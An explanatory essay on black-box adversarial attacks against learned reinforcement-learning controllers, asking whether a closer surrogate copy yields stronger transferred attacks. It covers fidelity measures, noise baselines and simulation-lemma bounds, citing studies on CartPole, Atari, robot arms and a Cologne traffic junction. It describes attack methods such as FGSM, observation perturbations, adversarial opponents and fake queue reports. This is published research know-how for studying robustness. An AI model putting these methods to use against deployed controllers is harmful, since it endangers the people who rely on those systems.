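# Does a more accurate model of a learned controller make attacks on it more successful?

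## The claim and the setting it is made in

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a trained model that maps what it observes to an action at each step. Such controllers are used to play video games, make simulated robots walk and time traffic lights. Like image classifiers, they can fail when an attacker makes small, well-chosen changes to their input. An attacker who can read the model's parameters can compute which changes to make. Without that access, an attacker can train a copy of the controller from its visible behaviour, find an attack that works on the copy, and use it on the original. It is natural to expect a closer copy to give a better attack, and researchers have said so more than once, sometimes alongside results of their own that do not fit this expectation well.

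### A controller on a cart

CartPole is a small simulation, usually the first one that students of the field meet. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state is the information that determines what can happen next, which here is the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast the pole is tipping. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the controller. In CartPole that is all four numbers, but a robot with one camera gets much less than the full state. For this reason, the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes state from observation throughout.

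Each push is an action. After each step, the simulation gives a reward of 1 as long as the pole is still up, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Episodes are capped at 500 steps, so a perfect controller gets a return of 500. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that train a controller by trial and error to make its return large. Most of these methods discount future rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

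Two quantities describe how well a policy $\pi$ will do. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ if the controller follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return if the controller first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. When the pole leans right, pushing right has a higher Q-value than pushing left because it brings the cart back under the pole. A Q-network is a neural network that learns to estimate Q-values, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate.

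### False observations and hostile opponents

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy.

An observation attack makes small changes to what the victim (the controller under attack) observes but not to the true state of the system, so it does harm only if it changes what the controller does. For example, when a controller is balancing a pole that leans slightly to the right, the attack can make the pole appear to lean slightly to the left, and the controller then pushes the wrong way. A budget, usually written $\varepsilon$, limits how much the attacker may change any one number in the observation.

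An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make the victim fail by acting in the shared environment. The victim's sensors work properly and its observations are accurate. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a simulated human learned to make a robot freeze by loitering around a corner, and in one typical run the robot stood still for the whole episode. The victims in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) were simulated humanoids in two-player contests such as a penalty shootout. An attacker can train such an opponent directly against the victim or against a copy of it. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) points out that a copy is difficult to fit because the opponent's behaviour shapes the situations the victim meets, so the training data for the copy shift whenever the opponent changes.

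### Attacking through a copy

In a surrogate attack, the attacker records the victim controller's inputs and actions and fits her own model, the surrogate, to those records. She then works out an attack on the surrogate, whose parameters she knows, and applies it to the victim. If it also works on the victim, the attack has transferred.

Behaviour cloning fits the surrogate to the records by training it to predict the victim's action from the victim's observation. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) lets the surrogate act in the environment while a second network learns to distinguish its behaviour from the victim's, and rewards the surrogate for behaviour that the second network classifies as the victim's.

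For the attack, the usual tools need a gradient, meaning the direction in which a small change of input raises some measure of error fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step and moves every input number by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each, pulls the result back inside the budget.

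### What the attacker is allowed to know

Studies of these attacks differ most in what they give the attacker. Of the levels below, only the last gives white-box access, and the rest give black-box access.

| The attacker has | What it lets her build |
|---|---|
| States only | A predictor of the next state, which carries traces of the victim's choices |
| States and rewards | An estimate of how well the victim is doing in each state |
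| States and actions | A clone, fitted to the situations the victim happens to meet |
| Queries | A clone, fitted to inputs of her own choosing |
| The training environment | Her own controller for the same task |
| The victim's parameters | Exact gradients, with no copy needed |

In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) tested the three lowest rungs on four Atari games and compared them with an attacker who had the game and could train an agent of the victim's type. In all four games, clones fitted to the victim's actions did about as much damage as that attacker. Attacks using value estimators generally needed larger changes to the picture. Those using next-frame predictors usually did worse still, but they did roughly as well as the others in Breakout, where the next frame doesn't depend on chance.

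The levels of attacker knowledge are therefore not strictly ordered. Access to the environment does not reveal how a particular victim behaves, and observing the victim can make up for lacking that access. The evaluation of *SEBA* (2025), an attack on controllers that work from images, therefore counts queries to the environment and queries to the victim separately. The surrogate in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) learns from demonstrations of safe behaviour and never queries the victim, so any resemblance between the two is a by-product. The levels cover only what the attacker knows, and for observation attacks each one also assumes that the attacker can alter the input.

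### From classifiers to controllers

The surrogate attack in its present form comes from work on image classifiers. Earlier attackers needed either the target's parameters or a large labelled dataset to train their own model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, needed neither. They started with 100 to 150 images of handwritten digits and queried the target only for its label on each. They trained a substitute model on these labels, shifted each image slightly in a direction that changed the substitute's output, and queried the target for labels on the new images. Each round doubled the set, so six rounds turned 100 images into 6,400.

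Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier that the company MetaMind hosted online, which had 94.97% accuracy. The better of their two substitutes got 81.20% of test digits right, and 84.24% of the images altered to fool it also fooled the target. The other substitute, which started from digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, was 14 points less accurate, at 67.00%, but its transfer rate was less than six points lower, at 78.72%. On traffic signs, attacks made with a substitute of 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those made with two substitutes of 71.42%, and the researchers concluded that accuracy and transfer had no strong correlation. They were measuring how often the substitute is right, not its fidelity, which is how often it does what the target does, mistakes included. The follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the method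 to other kinds of classifier and found that neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as substitutes for every type it studied except decision trees.

Studies of controllers came next. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, trained two Q-networks on the same stored experience of Pong, and more than 70% of the perturbations they made for one also worked on the other. They then used a replica to attack a victim while it was still learning, so that it learned to lose. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked trained controllers and found that attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, used imitations of CartPole controllers to attack the originals and reported that the attacks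 transferred better when the imitations were trained on more demonstrations.

Inkawhich and colleagues wrote that their results supported the hypothesis that models which approximate the victim's policy more directly give more transferable attacks. They also argued that an attacker does not need a model that closely resembles the victim. Attacks worked out on a next-frame predictor still transferred, even though it produces a different kind of output from a controller. In their view, it is enough for the two models to use the input in a similar way, so that their gradients have a similar shape (gradient alignment), even if their outputs differ.

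### Three strengths of the claim

"A better copy gives a better attack" can mean at least three things. For a fixed victim $V$ and budget, let $F(S)$ be the fidelity of a surrogate $S$, and let $D(S)$ be the damage to $V$ from the attack computed on $S$.

- (a) The ceiling: if $S$ matches $V$ exactly, the attacker can find the most damaging attack the budget allows.
- (b) The trend: among the surrogates an attacker might train, the average of $D(S)$ rises with $F(S)$.
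- (c) The ranking: for any two surrogates, if $F(S_1) > F(S_2)$ then $D(S_1) > D(S_2)$.

The ceiling is nearly a truism, since an attacker with an exact copy can try every candidate attack offline. But the copy must also match the controller on altered inputs that never come up in normal running, and the attacker needs a model of the environment as well to find the attack that reduces return the most, rather than one that only changes the next action. Even then, a given attack method may miss the best attack. Papernot and colleagues hardened a digit classifier by training it on altered images. FGSM succeeded 10.12% of the time when run on that classifier's own gradients, and 38.54% of the time when run on a substitute model and transferred to the classifier. They attribute the difference to the training, which flattens the gradients close to the training images, a flatness the substitute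 had not picked up. The substitute's advantage disappeared with heavier hardening.

The ceiling does not imply the trend, because it applies only to an exact copy and the trend covers every level of fidelity. Suppose surrogates with 80%, 90% and 99% fidelity yield attacks that succeed 50%, 40% and 30% of the time, and an exact copy yields one that always succeeds. The ceiling would hold, but every improvement short of an exact copy would make the attack less successful. The hardened classifier suggests how this could happen, since a substitute faithful enough to reproduce its flat gradients would have given FGSM less gradient information to use.

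The trend also doesn't establish that the more accurate of any two models will produce the more successful attacks, because individual pairs can go against an average. Papernot and colleagues trained nine substitutes of different architectures against one digit classifier and reported their task accuracy, which stands in for fidelity here. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 83%, and the share of attacks that transferred to the classifier ranged from 43% to 76%. The correlation between the two is about 0.88, which is hard to reconcile with their remark about the traffic signs. Yet attacks built on the substitute with 71.25% accuracy transferred 43.48% of the time, while those built on one with 70.75% accuracy transferred 54.45% of the time. Nine substitutes are also weak evidence for a trend, and architecture may explain what looks like an effect of accuracy, since the most accurate substitute shared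 the target's architecture and the largest drop in transfer came from removing the convolutional layers (the parts of a network suited to images).

A recent test on a controller gives the claim less support. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated a real junction in Cologne whose lights respond to queue lengths that vehicles report by radio. The attacker adds phantom cars to the queue on her own road. One surrogate learned from the full set of reports and matched 99% of the controller's decisions; another saw only the attacker's road and matched 79%. The average waiting time was 5.3 seconds without an attack. With ten phantom cars per lane, it rose to 16.7 seconds using the more accurate surrogate and 15.4 using the less accurate one. With twenty, the order reversed, to 26.7 and 27.2 seconds, but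 that difference is too small to be meaningful. A rule that uses no model and always reports the longest queue the budget allows raised the wait to 17.5 seconds with ten phantom cars per lane and 28.4 with twenty.

This is evidence against the ranking, and against any steep trend, but it comes from a setting where fidelity can make little difference. The attacker can only add cars, so it doesn't need a model to work out which way to change the counts. When Saleh and colleagues lifted that restriction and gave an attacker the controller's parameters, waiting time at the ten-car budget rose to 56.4 seconds, compared with 17.0 for an attacker who had the parameters but could still only add cars. If fidelity matters at this junction, its effect lies somewhere between those two figures, but they tested no surrogates with the restriction lifted.

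## What is measured: the accuracy of a model and the success of an attack

The accuracy of a surrogate can mean how often its outputs match its victim's, as at the Cologne junction, or how often they are correct, as in the attack on MetaMind's classifier. The success of an attack can mean how many of a controller's actions it changes or how much it lowers the controller's score. These measures can differ widely, because an attacker can change many actions while barely lowering the score.

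### Right answers and matching answers

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define both kinds of accuracy for classifiers. Let $S(x)$ and $V(x)$ be the labels that the surrogate and the victim give to an input $x$, let $y$ be the correct label, and let $P$ be the distribution from which the inputs come. Then

$$\text{task accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[S(x)=y], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x\sim P}[S(x)=V(x)]$$

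A surrogate that matches the victim on every possible input is functionally equivalent to it. Where the victim is wrong, a surrogate can't be both faithful to the victim and accurate on the task. Task accuracy also only loosely constrains fidelity. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs must agree on at least 80% of inputs, but they could agree on all of them.

A controller usually has no list of correct actions to be scored against, so return takes the place of task accuracy. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) requires a successful copy to collect nearly the same return as the victim and to choose its actions from nearly the same distribution. Similar returns do not ensure similar action distributions. One CartPole controller might hold the cart in the middle of the track while another lets it drift left before correcting. Both would get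 a return of 500, but in many states they would push in opposite directions.

### Four measures of fidelity

Many controllers give each action a probability. Write $p_s(a)$ for the victim's probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $q_s(a)$ for the surrogate's. The simplest measure is action agreement, the share of states in a set $X$ where both have the same most likely action:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{s\in X}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_a p_s(a)=\arg\max_a q_s(a)\right]$$

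Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, use the same formula for classifiers and call $X$ the reference set. It ignores how sure either model is. Total variation, which is half the L1 distance, takes the probabilities into account:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_s,q_s)=\tfrac12\sum_a |p_s(a)-q_s(a)|$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any group of actions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence works with ratios instead:

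$$\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\|\,q_s)=\sum_a p_s(a)\ln\frac{p_s(a)}{q_s(a)}$$

It has no upper limit, and it becomes very large when the surrogate almost rules out something the victim often does. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value. Behaviour cloning with the usual cross-entropy loss minimises it in the direction shown here. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing both models with their average $m_s=(p_s+q_s)/2$:

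$$\mathrm{JS}(p_s,q_s)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\|\,m_s)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q_s\,\|\,m_s)$$

This never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The formula in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* lacks the two factors of one half, so its values are double the usual ones. The last three measures apply to a single state, and studies average them over $X$ too. A Q-network outputs values rather than probabilities, so only agreement applies to it directly. For continuous actions such as motor torques, exact agreement almost never happens, so researchers use squared error instead.

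These measures can rank two copies differently. Suppose the victim pushes the cart left with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (left, right) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.49, 0.51) |
| Same top action as the victim | Yes | No |
| Total variation | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence from the victim | 1.57 | 0.0008 |
| JS divergence | 0.188 | 0.0002 |

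If every state were like this, copy A would have 100% agreement and copy B 0%, yet B is far closer by the other three measures. Which copy is better depends on how the victim uses its probabilities. If the victim samples its actions from them, B behaves almost exactly as it does. If it always takes the most likely action, only A's most likely action matches the victim's.

The choice matters to an attacker. FGSM needs a label to move away from, and Inkawhich and colleagues used the surrogate's own output as that label. An attack computed this way on copy B would make a push to the right less likely. If the victim responds to the altered input as B does, it becomes more inclined to push left, which it was going to do anyway. Copy A at least gives the attacker the correct action to discourage, the push to the left. None of the four measures covers gradient alignment. In *White-Box Adversarial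 Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper and colleagues, 2022), KL divergence and action agreement ranked imitators in different orders.

### Which states the average covers

A fidelity figure means little unless the set $X$ is given. Most studies use states that the victim visits in normal operation, because the attacker has records of those. But an attack feeds the victim altered observations, and the victim's resulting mistakes take it to states it would not otherwise have reached. Fidelity can differ a lot between the normal states, the altered observations and the newly reached states.

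Jagielski and colleagues measured how often surrogate classifiers agree with their victim on different kinds of input. They queried a victim trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and repeatedly trained surrogates on its answers. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures, 67.1% on pictures that FGSM had altered to fool the victim, and 60.2% on random pixels. Giving the surrogates the victim's random starting weights and order of training data raised these figures only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%. An attacker who reports 93% agreement may therefore have a surrogate that disagrees with the victim on about a third of the inputs she plans to use.

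The average also gives every state the same weight. In CartPole, a wrong prediction when the pole is upright and still has little effect on the attack, while one made as the pole starts to tip may cause the attack to fail. A surrogate with 99% agreement could make most of its errors at such moments.

### What counts as success

The most direct measure of an observation attack is the share of altered observations that change the victim's action. Most studies use "damage" to mean lost return, which is the victim's average return without an attack minus its average return under attack. An attack can change a large share of actions without reducing return much, because some actions matter much more than others and a good controller can correct a mistake at the next step.

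Return can miss harm that the reward does not cover. Some controllers have a separate safety cost, such as one point for every step above a speed limit. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, an attack on a simulated car raised this cost from 0.01 to 11.93 points per episode at the largest budget, while the car's return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. Total cost can also understate harm, because an attack that crashes the victim early leaves it fewer steps in which to break the rules. In one drone task, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264 between the smallest and largest budgets, and the share of flights that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, but total cost fell at the larger budgets.

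Other aims need other measures. For an adversarial policy in a two-player contest, the natural measure is the share of games it wins against the victim. An attacker may also want to induce a particular behaviour. Inkawhich and colleagues describe an earlier attack that lures the victim into a state the attacker chooses, which can succeed without reducing the victim's return. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue for also measuring episode length, since delays use energy and time even if the victims finish the task. Their attacks on teams of food-gathering agents lengthened episodes by up to 285%.

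The number of perturbations matters if each one risks detection. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked a Pong player only in frames where the player's value estimate was high, meaning that it was close to scoring. This took about 120 altered frames per episode and did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, which took about 125. The two attacks used the same gradients and differed only in timing, so a difference in damage between two studies may come from timing rather than from their surrogates.

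### Room for damage

Comparing surrogates also requires a victim that performs neither too badly nor too well under attack. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested robot-arm controllers trained on human demonstrations by five methods. For each method, they computed one fixed perturbation using a controller trained that way, added it to every camera image that another controller received, and recorded how often the arm still completed its task.

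One type of controller moved a can into a bin only 2% of the time without an attack, and never fit a square nut onto a peg. Attacks could not meaningfully lower these success rates, so this controller's results are not evidence of robustness. A recurrent controller succeeded on the nut task 51% of the time without an attack, but only 0% to 4% of the time under attacks from all five types of surrogate, including its own type. Every surrogate reduced success almost to zero, so these results cannot show whether a closer copy would have made the attack more effective. The usual remedy for this ceiling effect is to test several attack budgets, including some at which the attack works only part of the time.

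CartPole has a similar problem at the top of its score range. Episode length is capped, so a controller that is more skilled than a full score requires can lose some of that skill under attack and still get a full score. Two attacks of different strength would then both appear harmless.

### Why noise of equal size is the baseline

Some controllers fail when their input changes in any way. In the experiments by Kalra and colleagues, the recurrent controller lifted a cube 95% of the time without an attack and 41% of the time with random noise in its images. A perturbation computed on the simplest type of surrogate lowered the success rate to 34%. The full fall of 61 points overstates the surrogate's contribution, because random noise, which needs no surrogate, caused a fall of 54. The remaining seven points may be due to chance, since this controller's results varied a great deal between runs.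 The surrogate clearly added something that noise could not on the can task, where noise left a diffusion policy, another type of controller, at 99% and a perturbation from the same simple type of surrogate cut it to 31%.

The part of the damage that could depend on the surrogate is therefore

$$G(S)=D(S)-D(\text{noise})$$

where $D$ is damage, as before. For a fixed victim and budget, the subtraction does not change which surrogate comes first. It shows how much there is for fidelity to explain, and it can come out negative. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the surrogate attack beat random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget and fell behind it in the other three.

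Uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ is not equal in size to an FGSM change with the same budget, because the noise moves most input numbers by less than $\varepsilon$, while FGSM moves each by the full $\varepsilon$. Over many input numbers, the Euclidean length of the FGSM change is $\sqrt3$ (about 1.7) times that of the noise. A fairer comparison uses noise that moves each number by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down at random. Andam and colleagues include noise of this kind.

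An attack that uses the victim's own gradients gives an upper reference point. The demonstration-guided study compares random noise, attacks through a surrogate and attacks with the victim's gradients on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. It measures damage as the share of steps in which the robot broke its speed or turning limit or had already left the track. Random noise gave 8.0%. An attack that pushed the robot's action as far as possible from its normal choice gave 34.7% through the surrogate and 83.9% with the victim's gradients, so the surrogate achieved about 35% of the increase over noise that full access did. An attack that aimed at states a learned model marked as unsafe gave 65.2% through the surrogate and 81.9% with the victim's gradients, which puts the surrogate's share at about 77%. These shares are rough because there were only 5 to 19 runs per condition. Still, both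 attacks used the same surrogate, so its fidelity cannot explain the difference between them.

### Accurate predictions and weak attacks

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) used their own results to argue for the noise baseline in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*. Their attacker can watch the victim play but cannot query it or enter its training environment. They recorded 500 episodes and trained a sequence-to-sequence model to predict the victim's next action, or its next ten, from its current observation and its recent observations and actions.

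For victims trained as Q-networks, the models predicted the next action correctly 93% of the time in CartPole, 86% in Space Invaders and 97% in Pong. For ten actions ahead, the figures were 83%, 82% and 97%. These figures measure fidelity, because they count how often the predictions matched what the victim did, in records of ordinary play that the models had not seen.

Zhao and colleagues then ran FGSM and PGD on these models and added the resulting perturbations to the victim's current observation. They didn't change its earlier observations, because they assumed that an attacker cannot rewrite the victim's memory. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise of the same Euclidean length. In CartPole, the gradient attacks changed the victim's action more often than noise did for all three algorithms used to train victims. However, they lowered the victim's return hardly more than noise did.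 In the two Atari games, neither gradient method lowered return significantly more than noise did.

One reason is that a single wrong action rarely does a controller serious harm. Zhao and colleagues also found that results varied widely between runs, which they attributed to how close the victim was to danger when the attack began. With so much variation and only 20 runs per condition, their experiment could have missed a modest advantage over noise, but it does rule out the large one that prediction rates of up to 97% might suggest.

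They also noticed that the attacks became weaker the longer they ran. They suggested that this happens because the attacker's records show a competent victim, so they contain few states in which things have gone badly wrong, and a successful attack pushes the victim into exactly those states. The surrogate has little data on these states, so its predictions get worse, and so do the perturbations that the attacker computes from those predictions. Imitation learning has a similar well-known problem, in which a copy makes a small error, lands in a state its teacher never visited, and then makes a bigger error. On this account, the attack is limited by how well the attacker knows how the victim recovers from mistakes. An attacker who wants to cause one particular bad action has a further difficulty, because she may never have seen the victim take it.

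Zhao and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis. Testing it would require prediction rates for the states that the victim reached under attack, which they did not give. The hypothesis fits the drop in agreement that Jagielski and colleagues found on altered pictures, although a classifier's errors do not affect its next input as a controller's do.

The surrogates were more useful for what Zhao and colleagues call a time-bomb attack, in which the attacker alters a single observation to change the victim's action a set number of steps later. With a large budget, this worked more than 70% of the time for every game and victim they tried, often with little effect on the score. But it is a fairly weak test of control, because almost anything that diverts the course of a game will change some later action.

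Zhao and colleagues also made too broad a claim when they said that the attacks in earlier work had barely outperformed noise. Two years before, Kos and Song had found FGSM far stronger than random noise on Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on their victim, while FGSM did heavy damage with much smaller changes. But Kos and Song took their gradients from the victim itself rather than from a surrogate. The experiments also differ in the victims' training, the image size and the type of noise, so the contrast only suggests that a surrogate can predict 97% of a victim's actions in Pong and still have gradients that are much less effective for attacks than the victim's own.

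### What a study has to report

To test whether closer copies give better attacks, researchers need several surrogates of the same victim, with the attack method, timing and budget held fixed. For each surrogate, they should compare agreement on the altered observations with the share of actions changed, since both concern a single step. They should compare fidelity over the states the victim reaches under attack with the loss of return beyond what noise causes, or with safety cost or games lost if those are the attacker's aim. If the victim samples its actions from a distribution, they should use total variation or a divergence instead of agreement. Zhao and colleagues compared their attacks with noise, but they had only one next-action surrogate for each victim and measured its fidelity on ordinary play. Their results show that high fidelity on ordinary play is not enough for a strong attack,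 but they cannot show whether a better or worse surrogate would have done more damage.

Research on classifiers already measures both the accuracy of a model and the success of attacks made with it. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports how often a surrogate gives the same label as the victim and how often attacks made with the surrogate succeed.

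The noise baseline is now common in work on controllers. Kalra and colleagues include it, as does the demonstration-guided study. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to check whether unstructured noise is enough to cause safety violations. Andam and colleagues test several kinds of noise and report whichever did the most damage at each budget. They also show that noise is not the strongest attack available without a surrogate. One of their methods gives each member of a team a fixed pattern of changes, with the patterns at right angles to one another, and needs no knowledge of what the agents observe or do. In the food-gathering and warehouse tasks, it consistently did more damage than the most damaging noise, and often as much as an attack through an imitation of the victims. The rule that always reports the longest possible queue served a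 similar purpose at the Cologne junction.

Fidelity figures are harder to find alongside these baselines. The demonstration-guided study comes close to providing them. Corrupting the demonstrations that the attacker learns from increased the errors of her surrogate and her model of the environment by up to a factor of a hundred. In one driving task, the safety cost of the attack stayed between 0.71 and 1.25 times its original level. In a drone task, it fell in 14 of 15 conditions, to between 0.15 and 0.70 times its original level. The study gives these results only as ranges, so a reader cannot match the error of any one surrogate to the damage it did.

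## What theory guarantees when the attacker's model is nearly right

In practice, an attacker's copy of a controller is at best nearly exact, and a standard result in reinforcement learning limits how much the error can reduce the attack's success. This limit is easiest to derive for an adversarial policy, which is an opponent that the attacker trains against the copy and then uses against the victim.

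### One opponent against the victim and the copy

Suppose a fixed opponent $\mu$ plays against the victim $V$ and, separately, against the copy $S$. In every state $s$, assume that the total variation distance between the victim's action probabilities $p_s$ and the copy's $q_s$ is at most $e$, and that the opponent's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the state and the opponent's own action. Let $W_V^\mu(s)$ and $W_S^\mu(s)$ be the opponent's expected discounted reward from state $s$ against $V$ and $S$, respectively. Both lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

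A victim whose policy doesn't change is, as *Imitating Opponent to Win* points out, just part of the opponent's environment. If the opponent takes action $a$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

$$P_V(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b p_s(b)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

where $b$ runs over the victim's actions. Replacing $p_s$ with $q_s$ gives $P_S$. We can draw the victim's action and the copy's action together so that they coincide with probability at least $1-e$, and whenever they coincide the next state can be the same too. So $P_V$ and $P_S$ also differ by at most $e$ in total variation.

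Now let $D$ be the largest difference between $W_V^\mu$ and $W_S^\mu$ in any state. The difference in a given state has two parts. A share $e$ of the probability may lead to different next states, whose values differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. And even from the same next state, the two games may go on to differ by up to $D$. Both effects arrive one step later, so each is multiplied by $\gamma$:

$$D\le \frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}+\gamma D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D\le\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

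If the reward also depends on the victim's action, each step adds at most $e$ more, and the bound becomes $e/(1-\gamma)^2$. This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002 for learners with an imperfect model of their environment.

The attacker wants to know something slightly different, namely how much she loses by training on the copy. Let $\mu_S$ be the best opponent against the copy and $\mu^*$ the best against the victim. Then

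$$W_V^{\mu^*}-W_V^{\mu_S}=\left(W_V^{\mu^*}-W_S^{\mu^*}\right)+\left(W_S^{\mu^*}-W_S^{\mu_S}\right)+\left(W_S^{\mu_S}-W_V^{\mu_S}\right)$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\mu_S$ is the best opponent against the copy. Each of the other two is at most $D$, so the attacker loses at most $2D$. If her training stops short of the best opponent against the copy, the bound grows by that shortfall. The bound does not imply that the attack does harm, because the victim may have no weakness to exploit.

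### What the bound is worth in numbers

At $\gamma=0.99$ the opponent's total reward lies between 0 and 100, so a bound on the attacker's loss is informative only if it is below 100. The bound is 198 when $e=0.01$ and 19.8 when $e=0.001$. It drops below 100 only when $e$ is below about 0.005, which means the copy must be within about half a percentage point of the victim in every state.

Part of the trouble is the proof, which goes on charging for new errors after the two games have already parted. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the probability that they have not yet parted. For the case above, their result is

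$$D\le\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma e)}$$

and they give an example that reaches the limit exactly.

| Largest error $e$ in any state | Standard bound on $D$ | Standard bound on the loss | Lobel and Parr's $D$, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 198 | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

The better proof hardly helps at $e=0.01$, and a small game shows why no proof could help much. The opponent starts by entering one of two rooms, each with a gate that the victim controls. In the left room, the opponent collects 1 per step while the gate is open and nothing once it is shut. In the right room, it collects 0.02 per step while the gate is shut and 1 per step once it is open. The victim always keeps the left gate open and the right gate shut, so the left room is worth 100 and the right room 2. The copy does the same, except that at each step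 it has a 1% chance of moving the gate, which then stays in its new position. Against the copy, the left room is worth 50.3 and the right room 50.8. An opponent trained on the copy therefore goes right and collects 2 against the real victim, when it could have collected 100 by going left.

This copy's most likely action matches the victim's in every state, so its agreement is 100%. Its 1% error still misleads the attacker because, with a discount factor of 0.99, about a hundred steps matter, and the copy will probably deviate at least once in that time. At $e=0.001$, the left room is worth 91 against the copy and the right room is worth 11, so the attacker chooses correctly.

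### The same guarantee in terms of KL divergence

*Imitating Opponent to Win* has a related result, its Theorem 5.3, about an opponent that trains against stand-ins for the true victim. Let $\kappa$ be the largest KL divergence, over all states, between a stand-in and the true victim. Let $Y^*$ be the most that any opponent can win against the true victim, and $Y(\kappa)$ the most that one can win against the least favourable stand-in within $\kappa$. Then

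$$|Y(\kappa)-Y^*|\le\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln 2}\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\kappa}$$

where $R$ is the largest gap between the two players' rewards in a state, and $\kappa$ is in bits. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which says that total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ when KL is in nats. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the bound. For $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the possible outcomes run from $-100$ to 100, and the theorem limits the gap to less than that range only if $\kappa$ is below about 0.0003 bits. A copy that gives probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 where the victim has 0.51 and 0.49 is already too far away, with a bound of 396.

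The theorem also compares the best achievable results against two different victims, whereas a transferred attack uses one opponent, trained against the stand-in, on the true victim. The paper's rock-paper-scissors example shows the difference. An opponent trained against a victim that always plays rock learns to play paper and wins every game, but it loses every game if the victim switches to scissors. The best opponent for each victim still wins every game, so the gap in the theorem is zero. To cover the transferred opponent, one has to apply the underlying inequality to fixed opponents and double it, as above.

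### Why a bound does not rank copies

An upper bound on the loss that shrinks with $e$ limits only the worst case. It doesn't imply that attacks improve as $e$ shrinks, because a copy with large errors may do far better than its worst case. In the game with two rooms, another copy might have a 10% chance per step of shutting the left gate but never open the right one. Against this copy, the left room is worth 9.2 and the right room 2, so the attacker chooses the left room and gets the full 100. Yet the copy's largest error is ten times that of the first copy.

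Average agreement over states can be even more misleading, because a copy that matches the victim in more states can be less useful to the attacker. Suppose she can steer the victim into any one of 100 states. The victim blocks with its left or right arm in 99 of them, and freezes and loses in the other. Copy A matches the victim in the 99 states where it blocks, but also blocks in the state where the victim freezes. With copy A, the attacker finds no weakness, and if she picks a state at random, she has a 1% chance of success. Copy B matches the victim in only 60 states, but these include the one where the victim freezes, and in the other 40 it blocks with the wrong arm. With copy B, she finds the weakness and wins every time.

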